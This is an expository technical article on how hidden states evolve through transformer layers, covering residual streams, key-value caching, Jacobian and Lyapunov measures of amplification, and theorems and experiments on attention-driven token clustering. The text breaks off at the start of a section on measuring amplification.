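# How hidden representations move through transformer layers and change as context grows

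## What moves when a transformer processes text?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Given a text, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. To write, a program picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again. To compute the scores, the network represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer after layer. Researchers have described these updates with the mathematics of dynamical systems, with geometry, and by tracing individual components as an engineer traces a circuit. All three descriptions start from the same few equations.

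### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding, where $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer.

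Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. In the design that most open models now share, both kinds of block change the hidden state $h$ in the same way:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

In the pre-norm design, each block computes its output $F$ from a normalised copy of the hidden state $h$, then adds $F$ to the unnormalised $h$. Because blocks only add to $h$, the hidden state at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A value that an early block adds stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite.

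Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the ingredients as the Llama family uses them. The normalisation is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which brings the vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ and keeps its direction. (A learned scale factor follows, but one can fold it into the next weight matrix.) GPT-2 uses an older variant, layer normalisation, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that this variant, before its learned scale and shift, projects hidden states onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. With RMSNorm, a block's output depends on the direction of the hidden state and not on its length. A long residual stream is therefore hard to turn. The block adds the same vector whether $h$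 has length 10 or length 1,000, and that addition rotates the longer one far less.

Attention moves information between tokens. Stack the normalised hidden states of all tokens as the rows of a table $\tilde H$. An attention head multiplies this table by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token ($Q=\tilde H W_Q$, $K=\tilde H W_K$, $V=\tilde H W_V$), and then computes

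$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query. Row $i$, column $j$ of $QK^{\top}$ is the inner product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, a score for how well the two match. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so that the weights in a row are never negative and add up to one. Token $i$ then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. The matrix $M$ is the causal mask. It adds nothing to the score when $j$ is at or before $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes later, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Several heads run side by side, and one more matrix combines their outputs. Llama also rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so that the scores can reflect word order.

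The feed-forward block treats each token on its own. Its usual form, SwiGLU, is

$$F_{\text{ffn}}(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big)$$

Two matrices project the vector into a space typically three or four times as wide, $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two projections, and a third matrix brings the result back to $d$ numbers. SiLU is the function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones.

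A map is linear when doubling the input doubles the output and the output for a sum is the sum of the outputs. All the weight matrices are linear, and so is the residual addition. RMSNorm is nonlinear because it divides a vector by its own length, and softmax is nonlinear because it exponentiates. Attention has a further nonlinearity because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. If the attention weights $A$ are held fixed, the rest of the head is linear in $\tilde H$. SwiGLU applies the nonlinear function SiLU and also multiplies two projections of the same vector. If all of these steps were linear, the whole stack would reduce to a single matrix, and a given change to an embedding would have the same effect in every text. The nonlinear steps make that effect depend on the rest of the context.

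After the last block, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler divides these scores by the temperature, applies softmax and draws the next token.

### Three kinds of step

So far, the description has followed a fixed text through the layers. In use, the model also generates new tokens and switches between writing text and running an outside tool. Pakniyat indexes the layers by $\ell$, the generated tokens by $t$ and the switches by $k$.

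Each step from one layer to the next is deterministic, and a run through the network takes a fixed number of these steps. Generating a token takes a full run through all the layers and ends in a random draw, unless the sampler always picks the top-scoring token. The model can repeat this process more or less indefinitely. A tool call pauses generation while a search engine or code interpreter runs. The result then enters the context all at once, adding many tokens that the model did not write.

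Pakniyat complains that writers on control theory routinely conflate depth, the progression from layer to layer, with generation, the progression from token to token. The complaint seems fair, because a small change might grow from layer to layer and still leave the top-scoring token the same, in which case the text does not change at that step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, also separates depth and generation, treating them as two of three "clocks". The third is training, which changes the weights; they stay frozen during generation.

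The hidden states form a grid, with layers stacked upwards and tokens running from left to right. The depth path follows one token up a column from the first layer to the last, while the token path follows one layer along a row as the text advances. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call these the vertical and horizontal trajectories in *Chaos in reason*.

Each step along the depth path uses different weights, so the rule for getting from one point to the next changes at every step (mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous). Along the token path the network stays the same, but successive points belong to different tokens, and one point alone does not determine the next. For example, the hidden state of token 51 at layer 10 depends on the states of all 51 tokens at layer 9. A token path is in this sense a projection of a larger state, so two texts can pass through nearly the same point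 and then diverge because their earlier tokens differ.

### Why appended text leaves earlier states alone

In a causal transformer, the hidden states of earlier words cannot change as more text arrives. Pakniyat proves this layer by layer. The embeddings of the first $n$ tokens do not depend on token $n+1$. Suppose that their hidden states entering some layer do not depend on it either. Normalisation and the feed-forward block work on each token separately, so they cannot introduce a dependence. Attention combines information from different tokens, but the mask gives token $n+1$ zero weight in the update of every earlier token. The first $n$ states leaving the layer therefore do not depend on token $n+1$, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

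Because the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, software can store them at every layer in a key-value cache. For each new token, it computes only that token's query, key and value, then compares the query with the stored keys. The attention scores are the same as if the network had processed the whole text again. The cache adds no information to the residual stream entering each layer, since its entries can be rebuilt from that stream with a matrix multiplication per token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compared cached entries with rebuilt ones in six models from four architecture families.

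On real hardware, the equality does not always hold down to the bit, although Pakniyat describes it that way. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares runs with and without the cache for three open models (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B) on school mathematics problems, using the 16-bit arithmetic common in practice. The two runs produced different text every time, even when the sampler always took the top-scoring token. They differed because the two procedures add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding in 16 bits means that $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$. With 32-bit numbers, the differences shrank by about eight orders of magnitude and no token changed. The cache is therefore mathematically exact, but rounding makes the computed results slightly inexact. These errors remain in the stored keys and values, which are used again in processing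 every later token.

The proof also applies only when text is appended. If someone edits an early word, every state after it can change. If the text outgrows the context window and the software drops the oldest tokens, rerunning the model on the remaining tokens would produce different states, because those tokens had attended to the dropped ones.

As context grows, the hidden states of earlier tokens stay fixed, and only new tokens' states can reflect the added text. In "She walked to the bank and fed the ducks," the hidden states at "bank" are final before the model processes "ducks". Any evidence from "ducks" that the bank is a riverbank can appear only in the states at "ducks" and later tokens, which can attend back to "bank". To measure how context changes a representation, an experimenter therefore puts the same question after two different contexts and compares the hidden states at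 the question's tokens. The question has to come after the context because a question placed before a document has the same hidden states whatever the document says.

### How to measure the growth of a small change

Nudge a hidden state by a tiny amount and watch the output of the next block. The Jacobian is the matrix that records the response. Its entry in row $a$, column $b$ is the movement of output coordinate $a$ per unit of movement in input coordinate $b$. For a residual block it has the form

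$$J = I + \frac{\partial F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))}{\partial h}$$

where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the copy of $h$ that passes straight through. Since the block is nonlinear, $J$ is accurate only near one hidden state, and another text gives another $J$. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, treat it as the local linear description of a layer.

A two-dimensional example shows what one can read off such a matrix:

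$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix maps onto the same line, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a vector along that line. This matrix has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.5, with eigenvectors only about 8.5 degrees apart. Because both eigenvalues are below one, repeated applications of the matrix eventually shrink every nudge toward zero. But some nudges grow first. The nudge $(0,1)$ has length 1. After one application it becomes $(2, 0.5)$, with length 2.06, and after two its length is 2.61. It then starts to shrink, and falls below its original length on the ninth application.

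Singular values measure this growth. Applying the matrix to every vector of length 1 produces an ellipse whose half-axes are the singular values, here 2.20 and 0.18. These are the largest and smallest factors by which a single application can scale a vector's length. A matrix like this, whose eigenvectors are not at right angles, is non-normal, and it can amplify a vector for a while even though its eigenvalues imply eventual decay.

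A matrix's eigenvalues can show rotation that its singular values miss. A matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees and scales it by 0.9 has two singular values of 0.9, as does a matrix that only scales by 0.9. The rotating matrix's eigenvalues are $0.9i$ and $-0.9i$, whose angles in the complex plane give the rotation. For this reason, Fernando and Guitchounts computed eigenvalues for trained models, whereas earlier spectral studies had relied on singular values.

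The Lyapunov exponent takes the question from one step to many. It is the average rate at which two nearby paths separate: with exponent $\lambda$, a gap of size $\delta$ grows to about $\delta e^{\lambda K}$ after $K$ steps. Farid obtains it over a finite number of steps by multiplying the Jacobians along the path and taking the largest singular value of the product:

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma_{\max}\big(J_K \cdots J_2 J_1\big)$$

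For the example matrix, this exponent is +0.79 after one step, +0.08 after six and −0.06 after twelve. It approaches −0.22 as the matrix is applied indefinitely, so its sign depends on the number of steps. Transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers by Farid's count, so the depth path never reaches the long-run limit. A positive exponent across the layers shows that small changes grew on the way to the output, but it does not establish chaos in the textbook sense, which concerns what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. One also cannot infer the exponent from the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian, because the Jacobians differ between layers and the eigenvalues of a product of different matrices are in general not the products of their eigenvalues.

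### Layers as steps of a differential equation

A residual block computes "old state plus something that depends on the old state". The simplest numerical method for differential equations, Euler's, has the same form. To follow $dx/dt = f(x,t)$ it takes small steps of size $\delta$:

$$x(t+\delta) \approx x(t) + \delta\, f(x(t),t)$$

With $\delta = 1$ and the layer number as time, this is the residual update. Farid interprets the forward pass this way, with tokens as particles and attention as the force between them. This interpretation is appealing because it lets researchers use a century of theory about the stability and long-run behaviour of differential equations. Mathematicians have used that theory to prove, for simplified models, that attention makes tokens cluster.

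Euler's method is reliable when the steps are small. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) multiplies the attention and feed-forward outputs by a factor $\delta$ and shows that the scaled layer agrees with an Euler step up to an error of order $\delta^2$. The error appears because the feed-forward block acts on a state that attention has already changed. This result applies as $\delta$ goes to zero, but a real layer has $\delta = 1$. The paper's model also has a single attention head and leaves out normalisation and the causal mask.

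*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a deeper residual network should lie closer to its differential equation, because spreading a fixed stretch of time over more layers makes each step smaller. This works if the deeper network is a finer version of the same equation. Trained networks need not be, since every layer has its own weights and nothing forces neighbouring layers to resemble each other. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) proves a bound on the gap between a residual network and a matching differential equation, and the bound does not shrink with depth unless the layers vary smoothly. In one of the paper's counterexamples, $N$ layers have the weights $+1, -1, +1, -1, \ldots$ and each layer adds its squared weight divided by $N$. Starting from zero, the network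 ends at exactly 1. A differential equation whose weight varies smoothly between those values spends much of its time near zero weight and ends at 1/3, so the gap is 2/3 at any depth.

They also show that in networks with linear layers that start out similar and already have a small training error, gradient descent keeps neighbouring layers similar, and the network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper. For causal transformers, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves convergence on the assumption that the layer weights settle onto a limiting curve over depth. Without that assumption, the network only stays near an equation that changes with every added layer. The limit also depends on the size of the updates. If each block's output shrinks like one over the number of layers, the limit is an ordinary differential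 equation. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) explains that if the output shrinks like one over the square root of that number, random initial weights leave noise in the limit, and the equation is stochastic.

*Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) tries the comparison on pretrained language models. It treats each attention and feed-forward update as a single Euler step and replaces it with a more accurate solver that evaluates the same weights at intermediate states. The loss fell for every solver configuration over 20,000 further training steps, which shows that the weights can adapt to a finer solver. This is weak evidence that the original model was following a smooth curve, since the retraining could have created the smoothness. We can't assume that a theorem about the differential equation applies to a particular trained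 transformer without checking that model.

### What each kind of account tries to explain

Spectral analysis uses Jacobians to measure which directions of change the layers stretch, shrink or rotate, and how many of those directions still matter at the output. It does not require knowing what any direction represents. Geometric analysis measures how long the paths are, how sharply they turn and how many dimensions they fill. For instance, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the depth path as a chain of straight segments, one per residual update, that stays close to a curved surface. Circuit analysis identifies what specific components do, such as a head that copies from an earlier token or a feed-forward block that adds a feature, and shows that switching one off breaks a particular behaviour. Fernando and Guitchounts credit circuit work with finding out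 what individual components represent, but argue that it leaves open how later layers amplify, compress or redirect a disturbance. Spectral analysis has a different limitation, since a large singular value does not show what the stretched direction means or which head stretched it.

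## Does attention pull token representations together?

Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens. Averaging makes things more alike, so one might expect hidden states to drift together as they pass through the layers. Mathematicians have proved that in a simplified transformer with enough layers, all the hidden states converge to a single point. In trained language models, the amount of clustering ranges from heavy to almost none.

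### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, model each token as a particle that moves as depth increases. They keep attention, the residual connection and normalisation, and leave out the feed-forward blocks, the causal mask and all but one attention head. Depth is again a continuous variable $t$, with one layer as roughly one unit. Normalisation holds every token at length one, so the particles live on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. With $n$ tokens, token $i$ moves with velocity

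$$\dot x_i = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,V x_j\Big),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_j\rangle}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle Qx_i,\,Kx_k\rangle}}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value matrices, the angle brackets denote an inner product, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The sum is the usual output of an attention head. The projection $P_x y = y - \langle x,y\rangle x$ removes the part of that output along $x$, which would only change the length of the token's vector. The remaining part moves the token along the sphere.

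The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and it sets how sharply attention concentrates. At $\beta = 0$ every token gets equal weight, while at large $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the best matches. Real networks have no separate dial for it. The division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and the sizes of the learned query and key matrices determine it together, though some long-context models also raise it with the logarithm of the context length. (It is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling.)

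Most of the theorems assume that $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are identity matrices. A token then attends most to tokens that point in a similar direction, and moves toward them.

Two tokens on a circle are enough to see what $\beta$ does. Suppose they are an angle $a$ apart and all three matrices are the identity. A token's inner product with itself is 1, and with the other token it is $\cos a$, so the other token gets the weight $e^{\beta\cos a}/(e^{\beta}+e^{\beta\cos a})$. The token's own vector contributes nothing, because the projection removes it. The other token's vector has a sideways part of length $\sin a$. Both tokens move, so the angle between them shrinks at the rate

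$$-\dot a = \frac{2\,e^{\beta\cos a}\,\sin a}{e^{\beta}+e^{\beta\cos a}}$$

At 90 degrees, the rate is $2/(e^\beta+1)$, or about 0.54 radians per unit of depth for $\beta=1$ and 0.013 for $\beta=5$. When attention is sharp, each token attends almost entirely to itself, which doesn't change its direction. Integrating the rate shows that the angle takes 2.9 units of depth to shrink from 90 to 10 degrees for $\beta=1$ and about 18 for $\beta=5$, more than the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Once the tokens are close, $\beta$ has little effect, because the rate at small angles is approximately $a$.

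### What the clustering theorems say

Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews what mathematicians have proved about this model. With identity matrices, in three or more dimensions and at any $\beta\ge 0$, all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting position. The proof uses an energy that is largest when all tokens coincide:

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}$$

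Every token moves uphill on $E$, and a classical theorem on such flows guarantees that the tokens eventually come to rest. They could stop without all meeting at a single point. For example, two tokens at opposite ends of the sphere do not move, since $\sin a = 0$. But $E$ still rises in some direction from every such arrangement, so even a tiny nudge sets the tokens moving again, and only an exceptional set of starting positions leads to one. The circle needed a separate proof, which now covers all $\beta > -0.16$.

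Convergence is exponentially fast if all the tokens start in one hemisphere. With probability one, $n$ random points in $d\ge n$ dimensions meet this condition. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, that covers random starts of up to 4,096 tokens, but many prompts are now longer. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) treats the limit of infinitely many tokens, spread smoothly over the sphere. It proves exponential convergence to one point if the tokens' average is not zero and $\beta$ is small. For large $\beta$, it constructs a starting distribution on the circle from which tokens may settle into several clusters instead.

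Several clusters can also form temporarily when there are finitely many tokens and $\beta$ is large. Suppose the tokens start in a few well-separated groups. Rigollet describes how each group tightens within a time proportional to $\beta$, then stays nearly still for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. This long-lasting but temporary arrangement is called a metastable state. It lasts so long because, by the two-token formula, the weight on a token at angle $a$ is about $e^{-\beta(1-\cos a)}$ for large $\beta$, which falls exponentially as $\beta$ rises. In the limit of very large $\beta$, the closest pair of clusters merges while all the others stand still, then the next closest pair merges, and so on. The energy rises in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches. By one calculation, the first metastable state has on the order of $\sqrt\beta$ clusters.

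Real transformers have a limited number of layers, so the metastable phase seems more relevant to them than the final merging into a single point. It is also more useful, because a network can no longer distinguish tokens once they have all merged.

Older work on rank collapse describes a similar merged state. When all tokens have the same hidden state, the table of hidden states has rank one, so every row is a multiple of a single row. Farid cites a 2021 result by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas that stacks of pure attention lose rank doubly exponentially with depth. Those stacks have no residual connections, so each layer replaces a token's hidden state with an average. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) stresses that tokens quickly lump together without residual connections but can form a richer structure of clusters with them.

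The sphere model also connects to the study of synchronisation. In 1975 the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto described oscillators that pull on one another's phases:

$$\dot\psi_i = \omega_i + \frac{J}{n}\sum_{j}\sin(\psi_j-\psi_i)$$

Each oscillator $i$ has a phase $\psi_i$ and a natural frequency $\omega_i$, and $J$ is the strength of the coupling. If one writes each token on the circle as an angle $\psi_i$, the attention model with identity matrices becomes

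$$\dot\psi_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j}e^{\beta\cos(\psi_j-\psi_i)}\sin(\psi_j-\psi_i)$$

where $Z_i$ is the softmax denominator. At $\beta=0$ this is exactly Kuramoto's model with $J=1$ and all natural frequencies equal to zero. Such oscillators synchronise from almost every start, like metronomes on a shared board. A positive $\beta$ strengthens the pull between tokens that are already close, which is what lets separate clusters last. In Kuramoto's full model, oscillators with different natural frequencies resist synchrony, and they lock together only when $J$ exceeds a threshold. The idealised tokens have nothing corresponding to these frequencies, a gap that Farid returns to when comparing the theory with GPT-2.

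### What changes with learned matrices, positions and a causal mask

Trained value matrices are not the identity, and *The Emergence of Clusters* shows that their eigenvalues determine what the tokens converge to. The paper omits normalisation, so tokens can grow without limit, and it therefore tracks the rescaled tokens $e^{-tV}x_i$. It also assumes that $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the same at every depth.

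With $V$ equal to the identity, and under a positivity condition on the query and key matrices, the rescaled tokens approach the boundary of a convex polytope. From almost every starting position they reach its corners, which are far fewer than the tokens. If instead $V$ has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes. They agree on one coordinate, set by the leading eigenvector, but may differ in all the others. If $V$ is minus the identity, the unscaled tokens all shrink to the origin. Geshkovski and colleagues regard the hyperplane case as the closest to the value matrices that networks learn. If they are right, the realistic prediction is much weaker than the sphere model's convergence to a single point, since tokens that share one coordinate out of thousands can still carry very different information.

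Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, relax some of these assumptions, but their theory also omits normalisation. They combine the query, key and value matrices into conditions that predict whether tokens shrink to zero or grow without bound. Absolute positional encoding, which adds a position-dependent vector to each embedding, has little effect on which occurs. Rotary encoding, the rotation of queries and keys that Llama uses, makes unbounded growth more likely. They call this growth "divergence", which is misleading when thinking about clusters, because the growing tokens form a few groups that each move in a common direction. After normalisation, those groups would look like clusters. The result therefore shows that rotary encoding counteracts collapse to the origin, but it doesn't establish whether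 rotary encoding keeps token directions apart.

The causal mask changes the dynamics more. The first token can attend only to itself, so its equation is $\dot x_1 = P_{x_1}Vx_1$, whatever the queries and keys. If $V$ is the identity, the right-hand side is zero and the first token never moves. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved in 2024 that all the tokens then converge to the first token's starting position. If $V$ is symmetric with distinct eigenvalues, the first token turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\xi$, or its opposite, $-\xi$, whichever is closer to its starting position.

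Later tokens can also end up at either $\xi$ or $-\xi$. Any cluster at $\xi$ pulls on a token near $-\xi$, but the token's own vector, multiplied by $V$, also turns it toward $-\xi$. When attention is sharp, the token gives most of the weight to itself, so it can stay where it is. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that tokens under causal attention generally end up in two opposite clusters for this kind of $V$. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the conjecture and extends it to matrices that change with depth. The proof requires the largest eigenvalue of $V$ to be positive, and the paper gives a counterexample with negative eigenvalues in which a token settles somewhere else.

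Their main theorem shows that if a prompt's earlier tokens have already settled at $\xi$ or $-\xi$, the last token repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to one of those points, except along a single path. The theorem also assumes that $V$ is symmetric, that its eigenvectors stay the same from layer to layer, and that the query and key matrices have a special block structure. Nguyen and colleagues say that trained transformers are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly. They did see two opposite clusters in a simulation with grouped-query attention (the variant in Llama 3) and random weights. The simulation, though, moved 64 tokens in two dimensions through 5,000 blocks with shared weights, about fifty times the depth of the deepest models in Farid's count.

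### How normalisation sets the speed

The sphere model assumes Post-LN, the 2017 design that normalises the residual stream after every block. Current models mostly use pre-norm, where the stream can grow. In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) separate each token into a length $r$ and a direction. They show that the directions follow the same equation under every common scheme, except that their rate of change is divided by a factor that depends on the scheme. This factor is 1 for Post-LN and $r$ for pre-norm, so under pre-norm a longer residual stream changes direction more slowly, which also slows clustering.

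The comparison of clustering speeds starts with $n$ tokens of length $r_0$, all at right angles to one another, and sets $Q$, $K$ and $V$ to the identity. By symmetry, every pair has the same cosine similarity $\gamma$ at any given depth (the "equiangular" model), so $\gamma$ alone measures how far clustering has gone. The table gives the rate at which $\gamma$ rises, where $C$ is a constant that differs between rows.

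| Scheme | What it normalises | Rate at the start | Rate at great depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | the stream after each block | $2/(e^\beta+n-1)$ | $Ce^{-2t}$ |
| Pre-norm | the input of each block | $2/\big(r_0(e^\beta+n-1)\big)$ | $C/t^3$ |
| Mix-LN | as Post-LN in early layers, as pre-norm later | $2/(e^\beta+n-1)$ | $C/t^3$ |
| Peri-LN | the input and the output of each block | $2/\big(r_0\sqrt{e^{2\beta}+n-1}\big)$ | $C/t^3$ |
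| Square-root scaling | as Post-LN, with block outputs divided by $\sqrt{t+1}$ | $2/(e^\beta+n-1)$ | $Ce^{-4\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ |

For two tokens, the Post-LN entry reduces to the rate found above for tokens at 90 degrees.

Under pre-norm, once the tokens have nearly merged, each unit of depth adds a vector of length about one in their common direction, so their length $r$ grows like $t$. The remaining gap $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$ shrinks at the rate $2\varepsilon$ under Post-LN and $2\varepsilon/t$ under pre-norm, so it falls like $e^{-2t}$ under Post-LN and like $1/t^2$ under pre-norm. By these formulas, the gap shrinks between depth 10 and depth 100 by a factor of 100 under pre-norm and by a factor of $e^{180}$ under Post-LN. Rigollet takes this as support for the practical view that pre-norm makes better use of deep layers.

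Karagodin and colleagues favour Peri-LN, which Google's Gemma 3 reportedly uses, because it also moves tokens early on. With 1,000 tokens, $\beta=5$ and $r_0=1$, the starting rate is about 0.0017 for pre-norm and 0.013 for Peri-LN. The rates differ because averaging many unrelated vectors makes the attention output short, and Peri-LN rescales it to length one. Simulated transformers with random weights followed similar curves, but we can't infer from the simulations or the formulas what learned weights would do.

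### Do trained models cluster?

The first comparison with a trained network was encouraging for the theory. In *A Mathematical Perspective*, Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model whose layers all share one set of weights, and plotted the inner products between all pairs of tokens at different layers. The number of pairs with inner products near 1 grew up to layer 24, and the effect was stronger when they ran the same layer 48 times. ALBERT is a favourable test case because the theorems assume the same matrices at every layer, while GPT-2 and nearly all later models use different matrices in different layers.

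Farid measured alignment in GPT-2 over 20 prompts, using the length of the average of the tokens' unit vectors, known as the order parameter in the study of oscillators. It equals 1 if all tokens point the same way and $1/\sqrt n$ if $n$ tokens are at right angles to one another. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve blocks, much as the idealised model predicts. In the trained network, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

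The two networks end up about equally aligned, so the comparison does not show that training keeps GPT-2's tokens apart. The trained network differs in that its tokens are strongly aligned from the start, and their alignment then changes little with depth. The order parameter also cannot distinguish clustering from a direction that all tokens share. If every embedding contained the same large vector, the order parameter would be high even if the tokens differed in every other respect.

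A broader set of experiments appeared in *Part 1* of a series on the forum LessWrong about metastable clusters in trained transformers. The experiments covered the four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of ALBERT, and BERT, whose tokens can attend in both directions. The inputs were eight texts of about 23 to 512 tokens, including an encyclopedia article, a passage of the *Iliad*, Python code and French prose, plus a string of repeated full stops as a control. The main measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. GPT-2 large and ALBERT base were also run with random weights.

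| Network | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained | reaches about 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL, trained | about 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large, random | levels off around 0.75 |
| ALBERT base, trained, 12 passes (its normal depth) | about 0 |
| ALBERT base, trained, run well beyond 12 passes | about 1 |
| ALBERT base, random | 1 by about the third pass |
| ALBERT xlarge, trained, up to 48 passes | below about 0.30 |

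Training greatly reduced clustering in both models that were also tested in a random version. The post concludes that the architecture drives tokens toward collapse and that training adjusts the weights to counteract this. That conclusion fits the results for GPT-2 large and ALBERT base well, but it fits GPT-2 small less well, because the trained model is heavily clustered and the experiments include no random version of it.

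The GPT-2 small figure is also hard to reconcile with Farid's. If 97 percent of pairs have a similarity above 0.9, the order parameter must also be above 0.9, but Farid never measured it above 0.87. The prompts differ, and Farid measured the stream entering each block, which leaves out the last block's output. Either difference could explain the discrepancy, so I would not rely much on the exact level of clustering in GPT-2 small.

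The same experiments tested the energy $E$, which should rise at every layer in the idealised model. In every trained network, on every prompt and at every $\beta$ tried, $E$ rose over the full depth but fell by more than 0.1 percent in at least one layer. A fall means some pairs of tokens moved apart, which attention with identity matrices cannot cause. GPT-2 large with random weights also showed such falls on most prompts, so training is not their only possible source. ALBERT with random weights did not show them at low $\beta$. The post attributes the difference to GPT-2's 36 separate layers, whose matrices can rotate tokens as well as attract them.

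The evidence for metastable clusters is weaker than the evidence for clustering in general. When trained ALBERT base was run for 48 passes on the Wikipedia text, clusters lasted about 5 layers on average and 27 at most, with roughly 57 mergers. This looks like the predicted sequence of slow merging, but the clustering algorithm counted even a single pair of tokens as a cluster, and most of the 48 passes lie beyond the depth the network was trained for. In GPT-2, attention itself appeared to split tokens into separate groups, but random weights gave the same result, so the split came from the causal mask alone.

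### What the simplified model leaves out

Farid suggests that the missing parts of the model oppose synchrony, as the spread of natural frequencies does in Kuramoto's oscillators, but did not test this. The experiments above hint at which parts matter.

Finite depth almost certainly limits this clustering, so a theorem about infinite depth can be correct and still be a poor guide to the twelfth layer. At $\beta=5$, two tokens that start at right angles need 18 units of depth to come within 10 degrees of each other, and well-separated clusters need exponentially longer to merge. In ALBERT base, tokens show almost no clustering after 12 passes through the shared layer, but they collapse completely when the passes continue.

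Layer-specific weights are another plausible reason that tokens don't collapse completely. When every layer has the same value matrix, each one pulls tokens toward the same directions and the effects add up, but a later layer with a different matrix may pull them in other directions. Random ALBERT, which shares weights across layers, collapsed completely by the third pass, while random GPT-2 large levelled off at 0.75 over 36 layers. This fits the explanation, but the networks also differ in their masks and in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

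Feed-forward blocks can amplify small differences between tokens that attention has not yet averaged away. They could keep tokens apart in GPT-2, but they are not always enough. ALBERT has them too, and its token representations still collapse together when its layer is repeated enough times.

Separating these explanations would require changing one component of a trained network and measuring alignment again. Pham and colleagues come closest to doing this. When they removed both normalisation and the feed-forward blocks from GPT-2, the lengths of the token vectors grew without bound. They also trained a 24-layer model with constrained attention matrices. Even with normalisation and feed-forward blocks, its tokens still moved in groups with similar directions in the later layers, at least in a two-dimensional projection.

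## Which parts of a layer amplify a small change, and which damp it?

Feed-forward blocks may keep tokens apart by amplifying the small differences that attention leaves between them. To measure such amplification, Jaca and colleagues made small changes to the input of each block in a trained model and recorded the response. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a pre-norm model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers, and found much the same in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They conclude that attention and feed-forward blocks amplify small changes, while normalisation and residual connections counteract the growth. Their measurements support the claim about attention and feed-forward blocks well, but the claim about normalisation and residual connections needs a correction. Pre-norm normalisation limits what each block adds to a change but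 does not shrink the change already in the residual stream.

### Two measures of amplification

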